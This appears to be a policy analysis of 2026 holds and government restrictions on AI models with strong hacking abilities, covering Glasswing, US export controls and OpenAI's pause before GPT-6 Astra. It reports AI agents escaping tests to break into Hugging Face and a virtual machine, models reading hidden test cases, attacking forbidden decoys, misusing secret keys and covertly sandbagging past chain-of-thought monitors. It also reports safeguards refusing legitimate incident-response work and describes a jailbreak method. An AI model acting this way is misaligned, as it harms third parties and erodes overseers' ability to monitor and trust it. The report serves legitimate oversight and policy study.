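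Maintainers therefore accepted fixes for 23% of the issues, about twice Anthropic's share, and in less time. This suggests that sending a finished fix works better than sending a report, though the comparison is rough because these projects applied to take part and the issues may include bugs that matter little for security. Even with professional help, two-thirds of the issues had no patch.

Who owns the code also affects how quickly flaws are patched. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a scanning tool for companies. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Mozilla had the same advantage because it maintains Firefox itself.

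At least one repair seems to have reached users before a working attack did. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest with prizes for breaking into software. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. The timing suggests that some of them had been relying on the flaw, though teams can withdraw for other reasons. Since GPT-5.5 was on general sale, the case supports giving defenders good tools more than withholding a model from everyone else.

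### Checking the companies' numbers

Bruce Schneier, the security writer who had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, criticised the May results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw tells attackers where to look. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details when the disclosure period ends, so outsiders can eventually check the findings.

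Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared this ledger with the dashboard after almost five months of Glasswing. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, which may explain part of the difference, but Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. If the ledger was right, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the candidates.

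Claude's severity ratings are also too high. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked some of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious and agreed with that rating for only 62%. The headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws could be considerably too high if Glasswing's partners relied on the model's ratings.

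Anthropic's figure for valid findings was 94% by November, but it covers only the findings that security firms reviewed, and it counts any real bug, including duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Garrity cites the curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data. Of five findings from Mythos, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a security flaw.

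Even perfect counts would not show how much safer anyone became. Neither company had a comparison group of similar projects that got money, engineers and a public model but not the restricted one. Glasswing also drew attention to software security, and Anthropic says it prompted other organisations to scan their code with public models. Some repairs would have happened without a hold, and the publicity around the hold led to others. The number of attacks the repairs prevented is even harder to estimate.

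### People who got past the controls

In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was reserving it for chosen partners. Anthropic still had the weights on servers under its control, so this was less serious than the LLaMA leak, after which anyone could keep a copy. But every new partner adds accounts and employees through which outsiders could gain access, so a programme becomes harder to secure as it admits more of the people who need it.

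OpenAI tries to reduce that risk by working through security companies. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike can use OpenAI's restricted models for their customers without giving those customers access. The firm and the customer agree what to test, and people review the findings before anyone acts on them.

Attackers do not need approval if they can trick the public version, as the AI Security Institute's researchers did with GPT-5.5 in April.

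Approved users can also lose control of a model by accident. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain whatever runs inside it. The model escaped three times, the third time by combining three previously unknown flaws it had found itself. Virtual machines may therefore fail to contain such models, though they are commonly used for this. Checking users' identities does not prevent such accidents. OpenAI advises approved users to keep the models away from important systems and to review what the models do.

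### When safeguards turned a defender away

Controls that are too strict can leave defenders without help in an emergency. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. OpenAI later established that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what had happened.

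Hugging Face's staff first tried leading American models through their ordinary APIs, but safeguards blocked the real attack commands they needed to submit. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company complained that the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model on its own computers also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving the company.

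In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work. Hugging Face was among those hindered by the false alarms that Anthropic had accepted in order to release Fable 5 quickly. The attacking models, meanwhile, were running with reduced safeguards for the test.

Hugging Face recommended that defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it, but it did not conclude that AI companies should drop their safeguards. OpenAI (2026) responded by admitting Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber by 21 July, about a week after the attack ended. Even a few days is too long for a company under attack to wait for approval, so AI companies would need to approve likely targets in advance or offer an emergency route.

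The case also weakens the argument that tight restrictions favour defenders. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking but was good enough for this job, and attackers could download it too. However, one incident cannot show how often safeguards obstruct defenders, and many victims of an attack would lack the staff or hardware to do what Hugging Face did.

### Who had to wait

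Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners were all based in the United States, and most were very large companies. Choosing them made sense as a way to protect many people quickly, because a repair by Apple or Microsoft reaches an enormous number of users. It also gave some of the world's richest companies first use of the best security tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, which help maintainers, and repairs soon proved to be the bottleneck.

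The June expansion added organisations from more than 15 countries and from industries such as water, power and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members were well under 1% of that number. Anthropic responded to calls for wider access by saying that better safeguards had to come first and that it would keep adding members in the meantime.

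Academics did not fit easily into this scheme. Anthropic chose organisations largely for the software or infrastructure they run, and a university research group usually runs neither. OpenAI did include researchers among the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber, but access to its most permissive models still required extra vetting.

OpenAI has argued from the start for admitting as many legitimate defenders as possible, and in April it rejected the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it still sets the criteria and judges the applications. Its approach is more open than Anthropic's first one because a small firm can apply without an invitation.

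Small organisations often need support as well as permission to use a model. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that critical services have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences. On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months, mostly as subsidised use of its models, to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers. It also began a trial that combines access with training for public bodies and water systems. The following week it offered every verified government body Daybreak Blue at half price.

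The September commitment applied first to the United States, and OpenAI said it intended to extend it to partner countries in the following weeks. Meanwhile, a small water company elsewhere could apply for Daybreak without the subsidy or, if it had staff who knew how, run an open-weight model as Hugging Face had done.

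## Releases delayed at the US government's request

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. In June 2026 the US government forced the company to withdraw two newer models, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next one. For five days at the end of June, officials held back the best models of both leading developers at once. This is the closest so far to a test of joint restraint, but it was short and had no comparison group.

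### Two models withdrawn and one postponed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members on 9 June. On 12 June, it received an order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

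On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. The same day, OpenAI showed its new GPT-5.6 models but gave access only to customers the government had approved. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that roughly 100 companies and federal agencies had access to Mythos 5 and around 20 organisations had access to GPT-5.6.

| Model | Who had to wait | Period in 2026 | Days |
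|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone | 12 June to 1 July | 19 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The first American organisations to regain access | 12 to 26 June | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside the preview | 26 June to 9 July | 13 |

The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The delay for Mythos 5 is counted only until the government gave permission, but some organisations waited longer. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other American and foreign Glasswing partners. The 13-day figure for GPT-5.6 is based on the assumption that OpenAI would otherwise have sold it to everyone on 26 June. But OpenAI planned more testing during the preview, so it might have wanted some of that time anyway.

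### Who decided, and on what legal basis

Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the June controls through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering goods that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

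The Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model as a controlled technology, or a customer's online use of a model as an export. It said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that the order was lawful, because a customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights.

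The department could reply that distillation lets customers extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay's counterexample is object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes object code. An American Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the controls.

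Neither the order's criteria nor its legal basis was clear. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The 26 June letter exempted organisations named in an annex. Anthropic said these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate but, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

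Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had relied on, whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who could restore access (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, partly answered their questions in testimony to a House committee. He said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that technical assessment was the job of CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre.

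The US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios) reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI then sent the government customers' names and received feedback on them.

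Axios' *Scoop* reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a wide launch. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as mandatory.

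### What testers found and what the companies changed

The order against Anthropic followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic understood that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios, the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

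When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the suspension withheld no dangerous capabilities that attackers couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but Cybersecurity Dive noted that a coalition of leading security experts had made the same argument.

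The clearest result of the 19 days was a new misuse classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the returned model worse at coding and unwilling to answer basic biology questions. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for withdrawing the model from everyone looks weak.

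Anthropic also used the time to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could learn the technique. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale in advance, they could have argued about a score instead of whether any bypass justified a recall.

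CAISI also tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. Those changes are hard to identify from OpenAI's figures. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, says the flagship model's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those on previous models, but this figure doesn't compare the released version with the preview. The card also cites 700,000 hours of chip time spent on automated red-teaming, a figure OpenAI had already reported on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

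Besides searching for jailbreaks, OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could still finish ordinary work when the classifiers interrupted them. This was a sensible aim, since it is hard to find out without customers, but twenty organisations are a small sample.

Officials were mainly worried about customers using GPT-5.6 for hacking, but the most troubling results from outside testers concerned the model's tendency to take shortcuts in tests. METR, an independent evaluator, tried to measure how long a task the model could complete on its own. The model took shortcuts, such as reading hidden test cases, so often that METR could not give a reliable estimate. The result was 11.3 hours if shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5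 did, though still rarely.

On 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale, agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test began breaking into Hugging Face. Delaying a model's sale to customers does not protect against what a developer's models do during its own tests.

### Did rivals fill the gap?

The government's intervention partly solved a problem that had shortened earlier holds, which was that competitors released comparable models. OpenAI was selling one 16 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. In June it could not, because officials were holding back its new model too. The public had no model as capable as Fable 5 for the full 19 days. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the gap would have lasted 14 days, so delaying OpenAI's release added about five.

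Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July, and several people who tried both models thought it was more capable than GPT-5.6. The 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 therefore delayed access to that level of general ability by only about five days. For the other eight days, OpenAI lost sales while its competitor could sell. Officials could have avoided this by clearing both models for release at the same time, but they were handling each company separately.

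Chinese developers were outside the government's reach. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its programming subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* described the Saturday launch as unusual. Z.ai may have brought the date forward to attract Anthropic's stranded customers, but it must have trained the model well before the order.

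GLM-5.2 was a partial substitute for Fable 5. On a test of writing business documents and spreadsheets, it scored 1,266, against 1,587 for Fable 5 and 1,356 for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was still selling. On a test in which models fine-tune other models, GLM-5.2 scored 34.3% and Fable 5 scored 30.7%, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in hacking. Customers who lost Fable 5 could also go back to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

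GPT-5.6 would have faced stronger competition if officials had held it for longer. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, 20 days after the GPT-5.6 preview began, and DW reported that it rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks. Kimi K3 would have been on sale for the last ten days of a 30-day hold. In government tests, however, it could not yet carry out the most serious kind of browser attack, so a hold aimed only at that ability might have stayed useful for longer.

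American chip controls may not prevent this either. Tom's Hardware argued that GLM-5.2 showed a Chinese company could produce a strong open-weight model entirely on Chinese hardware, although Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's. In *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*, Park (2026) raised the possibility that China would restrict open releases itself. Such restrictions would do more to extend an American hold than anything Washington could order alone.

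The June order also differed from an ordinary hold in that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who could not lawfully use Mythos 5 again until 26 June. It may therefore have slowed work on the next model, which an ordinary hold does not do. Anthropic's American staff could continue working, and nobody has measured the effect on the company's research.

### Arguments over an informal licence

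Critics objected more to how officials handled testing than to testing itself. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that the system had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Because officials published no criteria and companies could not appeal, officials could favour one company over another without outsiders being able to tell.

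The government took Anthropic's models off the market with a surprise letter, while OpenAI negotiated a preview and kept its launch date. The difference gave people reason to wonder whether Anthropic was being singled out, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI had been showing officials its model since before the June order, while Anthropic's was already on sale when the concern arose. But Anthropic wrote that it too had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government before launch.

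The order also hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Amazon had found a weakness in Fable 5, the public version, but the order covered Mythos 5 too, so vetted defenders lost their best tool for finding software flaws.

Still, there is a good case for security testing before a wide release. If a government team finds a flaw like the one in GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, the developer can fix it while few people have access. Officials may also know about threats that a company cannot see. Altman, who disliked the restrictions, called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with transparent and fair procedures.

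Both companies said they did not want the June arrangements to become permanent. The government could keep the benefit of early testing without those arrangements if it published its criteria, set a deadline and applied the same process to every developer with a similar model.

### The voluntary federal review

President Trump had already ordered a more regular process. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with it to choose trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

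The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. A full review followed by a preview as long as GPT-5.6's would take 43 days.

The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been matching one another's models in a median of 23 days, so even with a 30-day review, a company that skipped it could often overtake one that waited. This gives each company a reason to skip the review unless it expects the government to punish it for doing so.

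The White House presented a framework to companies on 4 August and declined to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. But those risks do not explain why the White House also withheld the definition of a covered model and the rules for choosing partners.

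Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of the framework's terms, citing people familiar with them. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, even though these cannot be withdrawn once released. Their developers avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer models with the government's approval.

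During a review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. This could matter more than the 30 days. If the limits kept a company from using the model for its own research, the review would delay its next model as well as the sale of this one. But companies were to submit models close to launch, by which time their researchers might have been using them for months.

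Some developers were already cooperating. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 30 June, Anthropic promised earlier access to its models and safeguards, and Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July.

### The Accord and the law

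On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An audit might give a board grounds to postpone a release, but the company would still make the decision. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

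State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but does not let the state postpone a release. New York's legislature passed a bill that year forbidding the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor signed it only after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in Congress in June that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, so even these rules may not last.

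The European Union has a clearer legal power under Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave the Commission these powers from August 2026. They apply to the European market and do not require a waiting period before every launch.

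In the United States, a mandatory delay for every developer, such as the waiting period Amodei has proposed, would probably need a new law. Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led federal body whose decisions Congress and the public could question. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in June, would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of restricted technology over the internet. The department claimed to have this power already when it wrote to Anthropic. The act would cover only foreign users, so a company that could reliably check nationality could keep selling the same model to Americans.

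## OpenAI's safety pause before GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed both its research and the sale of a new model, although no law or government order required it to. It published more about how it used the time than developers had for earlier delays.

A security failure caused the pause. In July, OpenAI agents working on difficult hacking exercises escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other online services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and on an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. OpenAI's next model, Astra, was not involved.

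### From the break-in to general release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| After the break-in | OpenAI pauses certain frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra might be "Critical" in hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
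| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra to a limited set of organisations |
| 4 September | Astra reaches ordinary paying subscribers |

Astra became generally available on 4 September. OpenAI extended it to Business customers and Pro subscribers that day, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* gives the same date for the cheaper Plus plan, whose subscribers could use Astra for long tasks and programming but not in the ordinary chat window. The rollout was gradual, so some people waited longer. API customers had the model by the following week, according to OpenAI's business page *GPT‑6 Astra*. The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks. OpenAI first let only a small group of testers use Astra for these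 tasks, then let vetted defenders use it for some of them.

The length of the hold is less certain because OpenAI did not miss an announced release date. A spokesperson told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*) that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause and then because of extra safety work. Astra became generally available four weeks after the August warning, but it may not have been ready for sale when the warning was given. Forlini also reported that OpenAI needed time to add computing capacity for what it called "a very large model".

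### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI mainly paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause for the latest models the company meant to release. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI had also stopped frontier models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's workloads still had to be moved to safer systems, and safety research had priority.

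Smaller-scale training continued under stricter rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that some larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. Since OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week late and restarted the large run on 28 August, that hold lasted about six weeks at most. Neither post describes a pause in pretraining, the earlier stage when a model learns from a large body of text.

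OpenAI's staff had access to Astra weeks before its launch, but under new conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that each Astra model had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before employees could widely use it as a coding agent.

Unlike an ordinary hold, this pause delayed researchers as well as customers, so it probably set back the next version of Astra by part of those six weeks. Researchers could keep preparing the large run during the pause, and some of them had Astra to help. Astra scored 78% on a test of finding and fixing 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments. Those bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve.

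### Why OpenAI rated Astra as Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. The framework then requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

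OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also broke through an operating system's defences within 12 hours.

Other results were less dramatic. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws on which Kimi K3 had scored 32%, but OpenAI suspected it had memorized some of them in training. On 20 newer flaws, it produced working attacks at most 31.5% of the time. The outside testers at Irregular saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own expert tests.

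### A safer place to train models

During the delay, OpenAI rebuilt the systems in which it trains and tests models. It put stronger barriers around code that models write and separated risky work from the internet, so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach it. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and began using its models to attack the barriers continuously.

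OpenAI had good reason to want several layers of protection. In a new internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 practice targets inspired by software in the company's own systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one.

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored employees' use of frontier models and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and left some tests and training with tools unmonitored. The new system covers all such work for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful programs, which examine its reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

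OpenAI gave customers a similar monitor when it released Astra. The monitor can pause or end a task, but it runs alongside the model, so some harm could occur before it intervenes. It also does not cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces.

### What the tests measured

The system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on many tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
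| Hacking requests refused, despite attempts to trick the model | 59% | 91.5% | Better |
| Attacks on forbidden decoy targets | 55.4% | 0% | Better |
| Attempts to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% | Better |
| Attempts to get round an access warning | 64% | 19% | Better |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work, with customers' default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% | Better |
| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 | Better |
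| Tasks in that simulation where the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% | Worse |
| Safety score on hacking questions from real chats (maximum 1) | 0.983 | 0.970 | Worse |

For the refusal test, OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that would trick earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is partly due to the choice of prompts and doesn't measure its behavior in ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes Astra's score more convincing. The difference between the two models' scores is also far too large to be luck. Astra still gave unsafe help in 8.5% of cases, though OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the public product.

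OpenAI designed the decoy test after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the set of exercises behind the incident, and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs (OpenAI first reported 56%). When OpenAI repeated the test with a slightly updated version, the rate was 59.6%. Astra never attacked the decoys and solved 1.3% of the assigned tasks legitimately.

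The UK's AISI got a less reassuring result from a similar test. It simulated difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside its task, such as inventing identities to get harmful code into an open-source project. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, which suggests that it is much better at following an explicit rule than at inferring one. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better when the targets are real. But AISI noted that other companies' models had attacked a real environment after wrongly calling it simulated.

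The coding simulation also revealed some serious failures. When asked to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, Astra took the service's secret key and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat app. Astra searched for passwords and keys more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, though Astra's overall record was better.

### Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting or answering. Astra writes shorter notes that more often leave out evidence of misconduct. It is also better at controlling what they contain. When testers gave instructions for writing notes of medium length, such as to avoid certain words, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

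This matters most for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read their notes caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly.

Monitors that also saw the model's actions were much better at catching obvious misconduct. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a decoy, such a monitor caught every successful attack. Watching actions helps less when a model deliberately writes a poor answer, because the model may do nothing that looks suspicious. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking notes.

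The pause thus improved OpenAI's monitoring, but the new model was also harder to monitor. OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, arguing that the main protection is the model's own good behaviour. That argument depends heavily on behavioural tests, which are less reliable because of Astra's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its tests and did not consider the low rates of misconduct it found to be substantial evidence either way.

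### Gains from the pause and from earlier work

OpenAI called Astra's better behaviour "the culmination of several long-running alignment workstreams". These included changes to pretraining, which must have preceded the pause because OpenAI was already testing Astra's hacking ability by 7 August. OpenAI also had automated attackers before July and had used them in work on GPT-5.6. So most of the improvement in refusals probably came from earlier research.

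The cause of the decoy result is less clear. OpenAI created the test after the break-in but did not build training exercises to match it. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many other tasks. OpenAI also listed stronger alignment training among the changes made during the two-week pause, so some of the improvement may date from then.

The isolation and the wider monitoring resulted much more clearly from the pause, because OpenAI needed to stop or restrict risky work while it rebuilt the systems that had failed. But the company also said, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, much of what was missing in July was protections that OpenAI already had and could have applied to its own tests earlier.

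These figures compare two different models, so they cannot be used to measure the pause's effect. Comparing copies of Astra saved before and after the pause would be fairer, but it would still not show what OpenAI's researchers would have fixed if training had continued.

### What rivals did

Anthropic did not join the pause. According to Axios, it said on 14 August, a week after OpenAI's warning, that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a response like OpenAI's. In February, when it dropped its own commitment to pause, it had warned that pausing while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe.

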